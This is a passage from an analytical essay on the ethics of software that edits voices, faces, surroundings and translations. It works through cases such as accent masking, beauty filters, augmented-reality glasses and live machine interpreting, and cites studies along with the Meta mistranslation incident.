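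But callers may have better reasons for wanting to know where an agent is. Some would rather buy from companies that employ people in their own country, and others worry about where their personal data goes. According to CKOM, LeBlanc said masked accents could "mislead Canadians" into believing they were talking to people in Canada. A company that wants callers to believe this is deceiving them, and one that only wants callers to understand the agent is still misleading those who draw the wrong conclusion.

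Accents were never a very reliable guide to where an agent is, since plenty of people in Toronto have Indian accents and some agents in Manila sound American. Callers have a fair claim to know the agent's location, and a company could simply tell them. That would correct the false belief about outsourcing without making the agent reveal an accent that a caller might hold against them. It wouldn't protect the agent from callers who are hostile to all foreign call centres, but those callers would at least be reacting to a fact about the company.

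American lawmakers and regulators have proposed similar rules. According to congress.wiki's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, the Senate bill of that name would require businesses to disclose whether an agent is outside the United States and whether they are using AI, and to transfer the caller to an American agent on request. But destinationCRM's *Pending Legislation Could Upend AI in CRM* describes the bill as requiring companies to give the location only if the caller asks.

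It's unclear whether accent software would count as AI under such a rule, and the answer will depend on the final wording. Senator Ruben Gallego, one of the bill's authors, said it would require companies to tell people "if you're talking to an AI bot". A human agent with an edited accent isn't a bot, but a rule about any use of AI in customer service might well cover both.

On 26 March 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, proposed rules of its own. It asked for comment on several ideas, including making companies disclose a call centre's location during the call and requiring agents to be proficient in "American Standard English" (FCC, 2026). Disclosing the location would remove much of what is misleading about accent software. The language requirement might encourage companies to buy the software, if they thought an edited accent would help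 them comply.

The Canadian government had not published its promised AI strategy when Tech Newsday reported on the dispute in May, and it was unclear whether any rules would cover edited voices. LeBlanc, who spoke for an alliance of unions with more than 32,000 members in Canadian telecoms, wanted Canadians to know when a company was using AI. According to Unifor's *CTWA calls for federal leadership on use of AI by Canada’s telecom giants*, he blamed automation and offshoring for the loss of more than 20,000 jobs. Neither the unions nor Telus can be relied on to represent the offshore agents, because union members have an interest in making those agents easy to recognise and Telus has an interest in selling the software.

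The agents might welcome a tool that spares them abuse and having to repeat themselves. They might also resent spending eight hours a day sounding like somebody else because an employer decided the way they speak was a problem. Grossman could see the appeal of clearer calls but asked whether companies would also alter an Australian or British accent. Some British accents are very hard for Canadians to follow, so if companies wouldn't alter those, clarity can't be their only aim.

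Letting each agent turn the software on or off, without a penalty for turning it off, would at least make their consent real. An agent might use it for an angry caller and leave it off for the rest. Another option is to let callers switch it on when they can't follow what the agent is saying. The caller would then know about the edit, and so would the agents if the company told them that callers could do this. But a prejudiced caller could also use it to get a voice they find more acceptable, and an agent might reasonably not want to provide that.

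The customer whose "fifteen" became "fifty" had none of these choices. A short announcement at the start of the call would have given that customer a reason to ask the agent to read the amount back.

### Beauty filters and dating

The comparison with make-up excuses beauty filters only up to a point. Filters can change a person's appearance more than make-up, which can't physically narrow a nose. Their effects also disappear off screen, while make-up stays on the wearer's face. These differences matter most to people who plan to meet in person.

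For *Gender and Culture Differences in Perception of Deceptive Video Filter Use*, Herring, Dedema and colleagues (2022) interviewed 44 people who used video filters. Most were students, with backgrounds in China, India, South Korea, Spain or the United States. The researchers asked them to imagine meeting someone they had known only through video chats and finding that the person's face looked very different.

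Ten of the 44 interviewees said they would feel cheated or betrayed. Others felt surprised or sorry for the person, and many assumed the person lacked confidence. The interviewees were stricter when asked about a potential romantic partner. The number who respected the person's choice to use a filter fell from 15 to 4, and the number who would cut off contact rose from 3 to 12. One man couldn't think of a good reason to use a filter with a possible partner without telling her.

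Herring and colleagues conclude that beauty filters don't strongly affect how much young users trust each other. The interviews support this rather weakly. When asked the first version of the question, 27 people didn't mention trust. Of the 17 who did, 7 would still trust the person, 9 wouldn't and one was undecided. People who use filters are also likely to be more forgiving of them than people who don't.

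The change in their answers between the two versions is more useful than the totals, because the imaginary filter was the same in both and people were reacting to what they stood to lose by believing in it. YouTube's rule treats beauty filters as minor however much they change a face, which may be sensible for a cooking video. On a dating call, the size of the change matters more than what the app calls it. Someone who would be unrecognisable in person ought to mention the filter before the other person pays to travel to meet them.

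### Interviews and emergencies

Some edits to a voice could make decisions fairer. Guerouaou and colleagues give the example of interviewing.io, a company that built software to mask candidates' gender in technical interviews. A recruiter who can't tell whether a candidate is a man or a woman can't hold it against them. If the recruiter has agreed to use such a system, nobody is deceived, because both sides know that the voice doesn't indicate the candidate's gender.

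A candidate who secretly uses the same software is harder to defend, but could argue that the recruiter shouldn't have been judging gender or ethnicity anyway. That argument doesn't work for someone who uses software to sound confident when applying for a job as a negotiator, since the employer may reasonably want to know whether they stay calm. It works better for a programmer who gets nervous only in interviews, because that nervousness is weak evidence of how they would do the job.

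Perceivers can't always protect themselves by paying attention. Guerouaou and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which actors playing patients phoned medical emergency services. Doctors responded more urgently to callers whose voices sounded more dominant, but thought they were responding to a more urgent illness. If callers could buy a commanding voice, the main victims might be other patients waiting for an ambulance. These patients are neither sources nor perceivers, so the caller's consent, and even the doctor's knowledge that the voice was altered, would do little to protect them.

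Widespread use would also pressure people to edit themselves when they would rather not. Nobody blames a candidate for a shaky voice they can't control. Guerouaou and colleagues imagine a time when people ask, "why didn't you put stress-control on?" Candidates could still refuse, but they would seem careless, so their consent would mean less than it does now.

### Assistive voices

People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, may come to depend on a machine to speak. Many of these machine voices sound much the same whether the user is delighted or furious, so listeners can't hear how the person feels. Software that lets the user add a smile to the voice does something quite different from the waiter's device, even if the sound is identical. It makes the voice better evidence of the user's feelings, provided they use the smile when they mean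 it.

When someone with ALS speaks through an artificial voice, listeners normally know that it is artificial, and the user has chosen what it expresses. The user could still fake a smile, as anyone can, but it would be unfair to hold people with ALS to a higher standard of sincerity than people who can speak unaided.

A medical purpose isn't always enough, however. Guerouaou's depressed patient also has a doctor's recommendation, and uses the device to sound more enthusiastic with people close to them. The patient may find conversation easier and feel less of a burden. But relatives often listen to a depressed person's voice for signs that they are getting worse, and the device could hide those signs when they matter most. A doctor who recommended it should at least encourage the patient to tell one person about it who would know when to worry.

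## Changing what you yourself see and hear

The depressed patient in the French voice survey used a device to change how they sounded to relatives. A relative who found the sadness hard to bear could instead wear earbuds that made the patient sound cheerful. Nobody else would hear a difference, and the relative would know why the voice had improved. The survey's stories included edits to what the user hears, and participants minded secrecy much less when the user knew about the edit.

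There is a good argument for leaving the relative alone:

1. The wearer knows that the edit is on and what it changes, so it doesn't deceive them.
2. The wearer chose it.
3. What people see and hear is their own business.

Therefore the system should do as the wearer asks, and owes nobody anything more.

People already change what they see and hear without asking permission, for example by wearing sunglasses or earplugs. Content moderators use software that blurs disturbing pictures. *Augmented Reality, Augmented Epistemology, and the Real-World Web* (Turner, 2022) quotes Wolf and colleagues' view that people who cover a public advertisement in their own glasses claim only the space between the glasses and the sign. Colburn and colleagues add that a ban on lifelike virtual objects would restrict people's autonomy, because some want them for games, art or training.

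I think the argument is right about the moderators. It gets weaker as edits become more convincing and more automatic.

### Forgetting that the edit is on

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not seeing eye to eye*, imagine that you are colour-blind and have set your headset to replace green with blue. In a meeting where everyone wears a headset and looks at the same chart, a colleague keeps pointing at a green bar, but you see only a blue one. You leave confused and remember the setting only later.

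You chose that setting for a sensible reason and could have described it if asked, but you still had a false belief about the chart throughout the meeting. So the first premise is true of what wearers could recall, but often false of what they have in mind at the time.

People can also forget later which things were edited. *Using Visual Cues to Prevent Memory Confusion* (Petiot, Sauzéon and Dragicevic, 2025) discusses "source confusion", in which people remember something virtual as real, or the other way round. A wearer who knew at the time that the glasses had added a sign to a shop might sincerely tell a friend a month later that the sign was there.

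### Whether people can tell by looking

Forgetting would matter less if edits were easy to spot. In *Is It Real?*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested how easily people spot them. The 26 participants, aged 20 to 38, wore Apple Vision Pro headsets while they built with blocks, tidied a desk, chose between products and walked between tasks. They thought they were trying out helpful apps, but the software also added virtual objects and disguised real ones.

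| What the headset showed | What the 26 participants did |
| --- | --- |
| Virtual copies of real blocks | 22 mistook at least one for a real block |
| A bin disguised as a flower pot | 22 gave up on the task that needed the bin |
| A cup disguised as a pen holder | 17 gave up on the task that needed the cup |
| A file tray disguised as a fruit basket | 7 gave up on the task that needed the tray |
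| Virtual obstacles on the route | 23 walked round at least one, but only 3 took any for real |

The fruit basket worked badly because most people spotted the virtual fruit and realised there was a container underneath. But spotting a fake didn't always help. Eleven participants could tell that the flower on the bin was virtual, but they assumed the whole pot was too and never considered that something real might be there. The 20 people who knowingly walked round virtual obstacles were arguably wiser, since, as one of them pointed out, an obstacle might be hiding something real.

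Virtual logos and patterns also influenced 22 or 23 people in each choice between products, and many of them knew the decoration wasn't real. This is weaker evidence of confusion than it sounds, because the products in each pair were otherwise identical and participants had little else to choose by.

The experiment had no unedited condition. Wang and colleagues argue that nobody would give up on a bin in plain view, which is mostly fair, though people do overlook things on cluttered desks. The participants also hadn't chosen these edits, and someone who had asked the headset to disguise the bin would surely find it more easily. Still, the results suggest that wearers who have forgotten an edit can't count on noticing it by sight.

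Telling people about an edit may not be enough for them to detect it. *SwitchAR* (Wombacher, Li and Gugenheimer, 2025) gave 20 people video headsets, then replaced their live view of the room with a computer reconstruction. No participant noticed the switch, and only one noticed when the software later manipulated the view. Even after the researchers revealed that a manipulation had taken place and repeated the test, participants couldn't detect the switch.

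Altered text can be just as hard to catch. In *Demonstrating Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality*, Xiu and Gorlatova (2025) built a miniature city where users wearing a headset steer a toy car to a named building. The headset changed the label on the hospital to "hotel". Two of the three people in a pilot test didn't notice, and drove to the hospital when asked to find the hotel. Three people are too few to give a rate, but a false label looks just like a true one, so it is hard to see what could have alerted the two who missed it.

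All three teams used video headsets. For now, additions are probably easier to spot in see-through glasses.

heise online's *Researchers warn of visual attacks in Augmented Reality* describes one remedy, a "reality button" that hides every overlay at once. This would have removed the green bar in a second, but only if the wearer had thought to press it. Software can also look for suspicious overlays automatically. According to heise online, one detector caught almost 89 per cent of the manipulations in a set of test scenes, but Wang and colleagues put the delay for this kind of check at about 9.6 seconds, which is too slow to help someone stepping off a kerb.

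### Choosing a rule but not each edit

The second premise is that the wearer chose the edit. But the wearer usually chooses a rule, such as "hide clutter", and the system then decides what counts as clutter.

*FocusAdapt* (2026) examined how clutter affects people who are arranging a room or assembling blocks. Participants finished faster and found the work less demanding when there was less clutter, and even partial clearing helped. But they asked for a selective system under their own control rather than software that removes everything irrelevant to the task, partly because some irrelevant objects matter for personal reasons. Someone assembling a shelf may still want to see a photograph of their children, for example.

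Rixen, Hirzle and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Augmented Visual Alterations in Interpersonal Communication*, surveyed 64 people about imaginary glasses that recolour things to affect the wearer's mood or performance, for example by turning an intimidating interviewer's red tie blue. Participants generally liked the idea and said they would use it, but they wanted the glasses to inform them and let them make the final decision. Both are difficult because the glasses are supposed to work without the wearer noticing. A wearer could approve the rule "keep me calm" and still not know which of the colours they saw were real.

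Turner describes a more worrying case, in which two people with opposite politics walk through the same city. One expects it to be dirty and dangerous, and their glasses bring litter and graffiti into sharp focus and list recent crimes nearby. The other expects it to be pleasant, and a "reality blocker" hides the same litter. Neither has to ask for this. The glasses might have learned what each likes to look at, as social media feeds do now. Both may know that their glasses personalise the view and still come home with the wrong idea of how clean the city is.

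Companies also choose the default settings. O'Hagan and colleagues expect that some glasses will be cheap because advertisers subsidise them, and describe a shopper who has agreed to let the glasses point out bargains but doesn't know that they only point out one company's. The shopper consented to guidance, but not to the purpose behind it. On the definition used earlier, the company is deceiving the shopper if it wants them to think they are seeing the best deals.

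Colburn and colleagues recommend that glasses highlight virtual content by default, and that only the wearer should be able to turn the highlighting off. They would build this into the device's firmware, its most basic software, so that app developers couldn't bypass it. This seems right to me for things that glasses add. It is harder to apply to things they remove, because if the glasses erase litter from a pavement, there is nothing left to highlight. They would have to leave a smudge or an outline where the litter was, and many people who want to see a clean street wouldn't want that.

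### Turner on augmented reality and knowledge

Turner's wider subject is how people's knowledge would change if glasses or contact lenses replaced the phone and displayed web content over their surroundings. Some effects would be good. For example, labels on familiar faces could help people with Alzheimer's disease. But Turner expects three existing problems to get worse.

The first is distraction. Turner uses the psychologist J. J. Gibson's idea of an "affordance", an opportunity for action that people perceive in a thing. People see a chair, for example, as something to sit on. Virtual objects mostly draw attention, and a wearer can't put them away in a pocket.

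The second problem is what the philosopher Orestis Palermos calls "augmented skepticism". Normally, seeing a cup on the table in good light is enough for you to know it is there. If lifelike virtual cups were common, you would also have to touch it or walk round it. This doubt is much milder than doubting whether the physical world exists at all, but having to check would be a nuisance many times a day. The experiment by Wang and colleagues fits the prediction quite well, since their participants found touch a more reliable test than sight.

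People could mistake virtual objects for real ones, or the reverse. Someone might try to sit on a virtual sofa, or walk into a real wall because they think it's virtual. Colburn and colleagues point out that people may grab at a virtual handrail by reflex even when they know it isn't real. Knowing that an object is virtual therefore may not prevent a fall.

Palermos would require virtual objects to have fluorescent borders or be partly transparent. People then wouldn't have to check whether an object is real, but some products would lose the realism that makes them worth buying.

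The third problem Turner raises is the loss of a shared world, which McGill and colleagues also worry about. Someone wearing personalised glasses could seem to behave strangely because they are reacting to things you can't see.

Han and colleagues tested a small version of this. Fifty-two pairs of people sat face to face in headsets, memorised nine virtual objects on a table, and then agreed on a joint list of what they had seen. In the second round, the software secretly swapped the positions of either two or four objects for one person in each pair. Pairs with the larger mismatch moved less in step with each other, found the task more demanding, and had less confidence in their joint answer. The mismatch didn't affect how much they trusted their partner or the headset, so people doubted the answer they had reached together but not the device that had caused the problem.

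### Hazards and people in need

The third premise, that what people perceive is their own business, is false for drivers, because other people's safety depends on what drivers see. A windscreen that hid cyclists because the driver found them annoying would be unacceptable. Pedestrians do less damage, but other people still depend on what they notice.

O'Hagan and colleagues report a concern that people who use glasses to beautify their surroundings could end up removing poverty from sight. A commuter might set their glasses to hide people sleeping rough and show clean pavement instead. The commuter would still know that homelessness exists, but would be mistaken about whether anybody is lying on this stretch of pavement today, and could walk past someone having a heart attack without knowing it.

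People who cross the road to avoid a beggar still see that someone is there, and would probably notice if that person had collapsed. A commuter who has software remove beggars from view meant to avoid an uncomfortable feeling, but has also given up the chance to respond to an emergency. Software can't reliably tell a sleeping man from an unconscious one, so it shouldn't remove either.

It is also unclear whom people would blame. *Exploring the Effects of Head-Mounted Augmented Reality on Helping Behaviour* (Rixen, Belz and colleagues, 2023) reports an online video experiment with 294 people about help given with the aid of augmented reality. People in the position of the person helped attributed more of the help to the technology than the helpers did, and felt that it was due more of the thanks. If credit is this hard to divide, blame will be too, because the commuter could say that the glasses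 hid the man and the maker could say that the commuter told the glasses to.

### Masking faces to be fair

Hiding things about people can also have a good purpose. A manager could interview candidates through glasses that blur every face, so that looks, age and skin colour have less influence on the decision. Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions*, compare this to removing photographs from CVs and to blind orchestra auditions. The blur doesn't deceive the manager, who can see that the faces are blurred and wants them to be.

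Köbis and colleagues then ran three experiments, each with about 200 people, to test how blurring affects behaviour. In one game, participants split $2 between themselves and a partner. In another, they split $2 between the partner and the World Food Programme. This second game was meant to resemble an impartial decision, where blurring the partner might make participants less likely to favour them unfairly.

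| How participants saw their partners | Partner's share when blurred (first game) | Charity's share when partner was blurred (second game) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs, either all blurred or all clear | 14 cents less | No clear difference |
| Photographs, some blurred and some clear | 29 cents less | 20 cents more |
| Video calls of 30 seconds, some blurred and some clear | 17 cents less | 23 cents less |

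Across the three experiments, blurring made people about 15 per cent more selfish. The results for the charity were inconsistent, and Köbis and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation. So there is fairly good evidence that blurring makes people colder, but poor evidence that it makes them more impartial.

This doesn't show that the manager is wrong. Neither game asked anyone to compare qualifications, and a manager choosing between candidates isn't keeping money that would otherwise go to them. The researchers also assigned the blur at random. People who choose to turn it on may behave better than average if they want to be fair, or worse if they want to feel less guilty.

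One way to tell these two users apart is to ask whether they would mind the other person knowing about the blur. The manager can tell every candidate without defeating its purpose, but someone who blurs a person to make it easier to short-change them would rather keep quiet. Candidates who know about the blur could also object if it put them at a disadvantage, as it would for a deaf candidate whose sign language uses facial expressions as part of its grammar.

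### A missed warning

Software that removes sounds raises the same problems as software that removes sights. Take the hiker from the first section, whose headset keeps birdsong and drops other people's chatter. A cyclist comes up behind and shouts "On your left!" The shout is speech, so the headset removes it, as the hiker asked. The hiker drifts left to look at a bird, and the cyclist hits the hiker.

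Earplugs might have muffled the shout too, but they muffle everything, so people who wear them know they can't hear well and tend to look around. The headset leaves the birdsong clear and coming from the right tree, so the hiker seems to be hearing everything in the wood, and the quiet behind them feels like evidence that nobody is coming.

The maker could add an exception for warnings, but would then have to decide how readily the software should let speech through. Suppose that in 100 hours of walking, a hiker comes within earshot of 2 real warnings and 1,000 other remarks. If the software lets through 95 per cent of the warnings and 2 per cent of the other remarks, the hiker hears about 22 remarks, 20 of which aren't warnings. A stricter setting might let through only 5 of the other remarks but miss 20 per cent of the warnings instead of 5 per cent.

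A hiker who ticked "birdsong" never chose how strictly to filter out other sounds, so the maker has to decide. Commercial pressure favours stricter filtering, because customers notice unwanted chatter but rarely find out about a warning they didn't hear.

How quickly the software recognises a warning also matters. A cyclist riding at 5 metres a second who shouts from 15 metres away gives three seconds' notice. If the software takes one second to confirm that the sound is a warning, the listener has two seconds left to react.

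The headset should therefore do more than obey the hiker. Its maker should let likely warnings through, even if some chatter comes with them, and tell the hiker plainly that the headset will still miss some warnings. A hiker who wants total quiet could turn this exception off, just as people can choose to wear earplugs, though it would be better for everyone if hikers left it on when sharing a path with bicycles.

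Hearing aids should be allowed more latitude in editing sound. Someone with hearing loss might not hear a shout at all without one, and may need street noise turned down to hear a companion. A hearing aid should be judged against what its wearer would hear without it.

The cyclist has a complaint too. They gave a proper warning and reasonably believed the hiker had heard it. Large headphones would have given them a reason to slow down, but earbuds are easy to miss from behind.

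### The people in the picture

Most studies of people in the cyclist's position are small or based on imagined situations, but their findings agree. In a study reported in Neuroscience News' *Smart Glasses, Dumb Etiquette?*, five pairs discussed a desert survival exercise while one person in each pair wore Snap's glasses. The wearers felt less anxious, but their partners worried about secret recording and felt uncomfortable about filters altering their appearance. In *Consent in the Age of AR*, Rixen and Colley surveyed 148 people about glasses that display personal information and found that people were less comfortable when the information displayed was their own.

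In the survey about recolouring, Rixen and colleagues found people less comfortable with recolouring the other person in a conversation than with recolouring the wearer or an object. Changes to skin bothered them most. Surprisingly, participants who imagined wearing the glasses were more uneasy about this than those who imagined talking to the wearer. Many people apparently feel there is something wrong with altering a person this way, even when they control the change.

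*Why Do You Know That About Me?* (Perera, Pantidi and Regenbrecht, 2026) studied 54 people in a public café, using glasses that recognised people's faces and displayed facts about them. It concludes that such systems should rest on symmetry and consent, so that nobody has a power over others that those others lack. Symmetry is a useful idea for edits too, but it isn't enough, because two people who each secretly made the other look ridiculous would satisfy it.

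Requiring everyone's consent would give each stranger on a street a veto over what the wearer sees. Köbis and colleagues also point out that people who learn that somebody has blurred them may feel stressed or powerless. EU law may offer them little protection, since it exempts content that is not stored.

How much the wearer owes other people seems to depend on what they rely on the wearer to see. If the glasses blur a stranger in a crowd, the stranger loses almost nothing, provided the wearer can still see that someone is there. But in a conversation, the other person smiles and frowns assuming that the wearer can see their face. The wearer should tell them about the blur, and anyone too embarrassed to do so probably shouldn't be using it.

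Restyling is different because telling the person being restyled may not help. O'Hagan and colleagues quote the legal scholar Mark Lemley's question about people who use the technology to make others look ridiculous, or naked, without their knowledge. The wearer isn't deceived, and the victim may never find out, but it is still wrong. Telling the victim would only add to the humiliation. A system should refuse such a request, even if the wearer fully understands what they are asking for.

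Some edits would override what people have chosen to express. O'Hagan and colleagues imagine a sports fan who adds a virtual rainbow to their appearance to support gay rights, and other spectators whose glasses hide the rainbow or replace it with an opposing message. They suggest that some virtual additions might need to be protected as though they were physical. I would let spectators hide the rainbow but not replace it, because replacing it shows the fan expressing an opinion the fan rejects, while hiding it only keeps the spectator from learning the fan's opinion.

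Muting is a more serious version of hiding. Turner thinks that using technology to silence a person's actual voice would sometimes be a "testimonial injustice", a wrong done to someone as a source of knowledge. The clearest cases involve power, as when a manager mutes a junior engineer who keeps raising a safety problem. The engineer has reported the problem, but the manager hasn't heard it.

A system that hides anyone the wearer asks it to hide may serve her badly even when she has an excellent reason for asking. A woman might want her glasses to remove a violent former partner from view, just as she has blocked him on social media. But unlike blocking him online, this would not stop him from reaching her, and she would not see him coming.

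## Fidelity in live translation

A patient who speaks only Spanish gains nothing by switching off the software that translates her doctor's English, because she can't understand the original words. By contrast, a woman whose glasses hide a former partner could take them off and see him. Translation software also replaces every word the doctor says, so the newsroom rule against altering content would forbid all translation.

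Translation therefore needs another test: whether the new words convey what the speaker conveyed. This is usually called fidelity, and human interpreters have already written down in some detail what it requires.

### What interpreters promise

Under the *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005), from the American medical interpreting council NCIHC, interpreters aim to let everyone know precisely what each speaker has said. They must convey everything, even what seems redundant or rude, without adding, omitting or substituting anything, and must keep the speaker's tone and level of formality. If a doctor uses a difficult medical term, the interpreter may ask the doctor for a simpler one but shouldn't quietly supply it.

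Interpreters who leave out an important word must correct the mistake as soon as they can. When they speak for themselves, they say so, for example by beginning "I, the interpreter", because a patient might otherwise think the interpreter's question came from the doctor. The council surveyed 632 interpreters and 141 other people about the draft standards, and more than 90 per cent approved almost every one. Nevada Courts (2025) set much the same standard for court interpreters.

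The council is now revising its code. NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples*, part of the draft, asks for fidelity to the meaning of a message, including any uncertainty, humour or irony. NCIHC's *Introduction to the Revised Code* tells interpreters to judge each situation by its context and likely outcome instead of obeying rigid rules. This approach suits people who can notice a puzzled look and ask about it, but it gives much less guidance to engineers, who have to decide how the software will behave before they know who will be talking.

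Guidance on AI interpreting mostly adds duties for providers. In the *AUSIT Position Statement* (2025), written for the Australian professional body, Hlavac wants providers to tell people that software may do the interpreting and to let them refuse it without penalty or switch to a human at any time. According to CHCF's *AI and Language Access in Health Care* (2026), the US federal health department allows AI to support human interpreters but not to replace them in clinical, legal or consent-related settings.

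### How a system loses meaning

Most commercial systems work in stages. The software turns speech into text, translates the text and, if the listener wants sound, turns the translation into speech. Some newer models skip the written stage. In a staged system, an early mistake carries through to the end.

*Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) compared five commercial systems with 26 human interpreters working from English into Chinese. One of the recordings was an interview with Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who mentioned that some "engineering leads" there no longer wrote code. One system recognised "leads" as "leaks" and put a question mark after "who" later in the sentence. The resulting Chinese text contained a statement that engineering information had leaked inside Anthropic and a question about who was responsible. A human interpreter might also mishear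 the word, but would probably realise that a leak had nothing to do with the rest of the sentence.

The software also has to detect where one speaker stops and another starts. When Amodei said "thank you for having me" and the host replied "Not at all", one system merged the two remarks into one thanking the host for not making Amodei attend in person. Systems can also mistranslate a word they have recognised correctly. When Amodei described the steady "march" of progress, four of the five systems translated "march" as the month.

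Live systems have to start translating before the speaker finishes, which is risky in languages like German, where the decisive word often comes late. "Ich stimme Ihrem Vorschlag nach langer Überlegung nicht zu" means "After long thought, I do not agree to your proposal." Until "nicht", the eighth of the nine words, the speaker seems to be agreeing. Software that translates the first four words straight away will produce "I agree to your proposal". It can correct a caption a moment later, but it can't take back speech the listener has already heard.

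Live translation seems to improve when the system waits longer before translating. In German-to-English tests, *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2026) found that Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 ran 5.9 seconds behind the speaker and scored 88.6 for quality, while Hibiki-Zero ran 3.3 seconds behind and scored 79.5. The two systems differ in other ways, so the extra time may not explain the whole gap. A program also calculated the quality scores, and *EviSI* (2026) warns that measures designed for written translation may not reliably distinguish faithful rephrasing from real mistakes.

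Human interpreters lag the speaker by two to five seconds on average, according to *Toward Machine Interpreting*, a paper by Apple researchers (Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2025). Interpreters cope partly by starting with simple sentence structures that they can finish in several ways.

Tone is harder to preserve in translation than words. Song and Nakamura (2026), in *PACT*, report that existing systems can keep the content of speech or the sound of the voice but often struggle with emotion, rhythm and attitude. Some products, such as Google Meet, already imitate the speaker's tone and cadence, so Hlavac's statement that machine interpreting doesn't reproduce tone at all is too strong. However, imitating a speaker's cadence doesn't necessarily convey sarcasm.

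Many systems also remove hesitations. Züfle, Teleki and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation*, point out that this can make a speaker in a dubbed recording sound more confident than they were. They asked 18 people to judge the emotions in 80 extracts from English phone calls. Some heard the recording, some read a full transcript, and some read one without the hesitations and false starts. Readers of the cleaned-up transcript perceived more intense fear and sadness than readers of the full one, and agreed with each other more about whether the speaker's feelings were positive or negative.

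This is only moderate evidence that cleaning up speech distorts it. Sorting the answers a second way gave slightly fewer negative emotions for the cleaned-up transcripts, and nobody in this part of the study read a translation. But the evidence suggests that smooth text can make readers surer about a speaker's feelings than the original words justify.

Ding's raters took nearly the opposite view and marked systems down for reproducing hesitations that a human interpreter would filter out. In one sentence, Amodei said "you know" and "I think" twice each, and then "we probably, probably agreed". Ding's preferred Chinese version drops the fillers but keeps one "probably", which is a good compromise. Repeating the word adds little, but removing it would make a guess sound certain. If an engineer says that a valve will "probably" hold and the customer hears that it will hold, the customer is misled,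 and the engineer may later look like a liar.

### How often it happens

Ding's raters divided each extract into about 25 main points. They called an error major if it distorted, contradicted or left out a main point, and minor if it affected only precision. The overall score counts five minor errors as one major error:

score = major errors + (minor errors ÷ 5)

A system with 5 major errors and 10 minor ones therefore scores 7, and lower scores are better.

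On two extracts from a prepared speech by Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, the best system scored 7.0 each time, beating 22 of the 26 interpreters on one and 21 on the other. On two extracts from the Amodei interview, it beat only 3 interpreters on one and 6 on the other. Two of the other systems did worse than every interpreter on all four extracts.

The systems and the humans also made different kinds of mistake. These are the average numbers of errors in the first interview extract, which lasted about seven minutes:

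| Error | Five systems | Human interpreters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Got a main point wrong | 12.8 | 4.0 |
| Left out a main point | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Shifted the meaning slightly | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Left out a detail | 0.4 | 6.9 |
| Made the logic unclear | 6.0 | 1.9 |

The machines omitted less, but on average they got roughly half of the main points wrong, and even the best three averaged 11 such errors. Ding argues that an omitted detail leaves listeners with less information, while a distortion can leave them with wrong information and no sign that it is wrong. This is again the difference between ignorance and error, though an omission can also lead to error. A patient who never hears that a drug has a side effect may conclude that it has none.

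Listeners can spot some translation errors because the result is absurd. One system translated a sentence about Google's Sycamore quantum computer into a Chinese sentence in which Google became a towering tree. Better systems produce more natural sentences, so listeners have less reason to doubt the ones that are wrong.

Ding tested the versions available in February 2026 on one speech and one interview, in one pair of languages. The systems may have improved since. But the test used good recordings of native speakers with standard accents, conditions that many real calls don't meet. The study scored only the final text on the screen, so it didn't count errors that a system displayed and then corrected.

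### A false death notice

In July 2025 Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted in Kannada that he had paid his respects to the actress B. Saroja Devi, who had just died. Meta automatically translated the post into English as saying that "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday". Orie reports in *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister’s death* that the company apologised and said it had fixed the problem.

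*Meta Apologises to Karnataka CM Over Translation Glitch Declaring Him ‘Dead’* (Majumdar, 2025) reproduces the full translation, which shows roughly what happened. Almost everything in the original is there, including the actress, her body and the last respects, so a check for omissions would have found very little wrong. But Kannada puts a phrase like "who died yesterday" before the name it describes, and the software seems to have attached it to the preceding name instead. It also apparently took the full stop after the initial "B." for the end of a sentence.

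Siddaramaiah complained that faulty translation was distorting facts and misleading users, and called it especially dangerous in official communication, according to The Week's *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue* (2025). He had some reason to feel wronged, because the false news appeared under his name and anyone who read only English would have thought his office had announced it.

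This was a written post, so Meta had time to check the translation and Kannada speakers could compare it with the original. On a live call, a similar mistake about a patient's relative might last two seconds and leave no text. The listener would believe the relative had died and offer condolences, and the speaker would not know why.

### An insult made polite

Designing a system to avoid offensive language can also make it lose meaning. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that language models with safety training sometimes refuse to translate toxic text, but *Omnilingual MT* (2026) found that the systems it tested reliably preserved how toxic the original was. Both papers studied written text.

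*Omnilingual MT* mainly tested for "added toxicity", where a translation is more offensive than its source. A classifier scores both texts, and the researchers adjust the scores for each language before subtracting the source's score from the translation's. They flag a translation only if the difference is large and the translation itself looks toxic. The test therefore can't detect an insult that was translated as a polite remark, because the difference would be negative.

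Suppose Rosa, a tenant, is on a translated call with her landlord, who has kept her deposit. She says "Usted es un ladrón" ("You are a thief"). The software translates this as "I'm not happy about the deposit." The landlord replies pleasantly that he will look into it next month.

The landlord now thinks Rosa is mildly annoyed, when she has actually accused him of a crime and may be about to call a lawyer. Rosa wrongly believes he heard the accusation and dismissed it. Neither of them heard anything that would reveal the misunderstanding.

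If the maker built the filter to make angry callers seem calm, it meant to mislead landlords, and the softening is deception. If the model learned from polite text and nobody checked how it handled insults, the maker has misled both people through carelessness. Rosa's complaint is much the same in both cases. She chose a strong word so that the landlord would take her seriously, and the software gave him a weaker one as though it were hers. She lost what NCIHC calls "communicative autonomy", the right to express yourself in your own words and style.

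If the landlord doesn't want to hear insults, he could set the software to replace them with a beep. He would know that Rosa had said something rude and could ask what it was, and the software wouldn't attribute to her anything she didn't say. Rosa should know about the beep too, since she might prefer to rephrase.

### The case for repairing what people say

One can reasonably argue that a good interpreter should sometimes change a speaker's words. Sperber and colleagues draw on a handbook by the conference interpreter Roderick Jones, who holds that what a speaker meant matters more than what they said. If a finance minister says "million" and obviously means "billion", Jones would have the interpreter either correct it silently or tell the audience there is some doubt. If the interpreter translated the slip exactly, the audience might blame the interpreter and stop trusting the rest of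 the translation.

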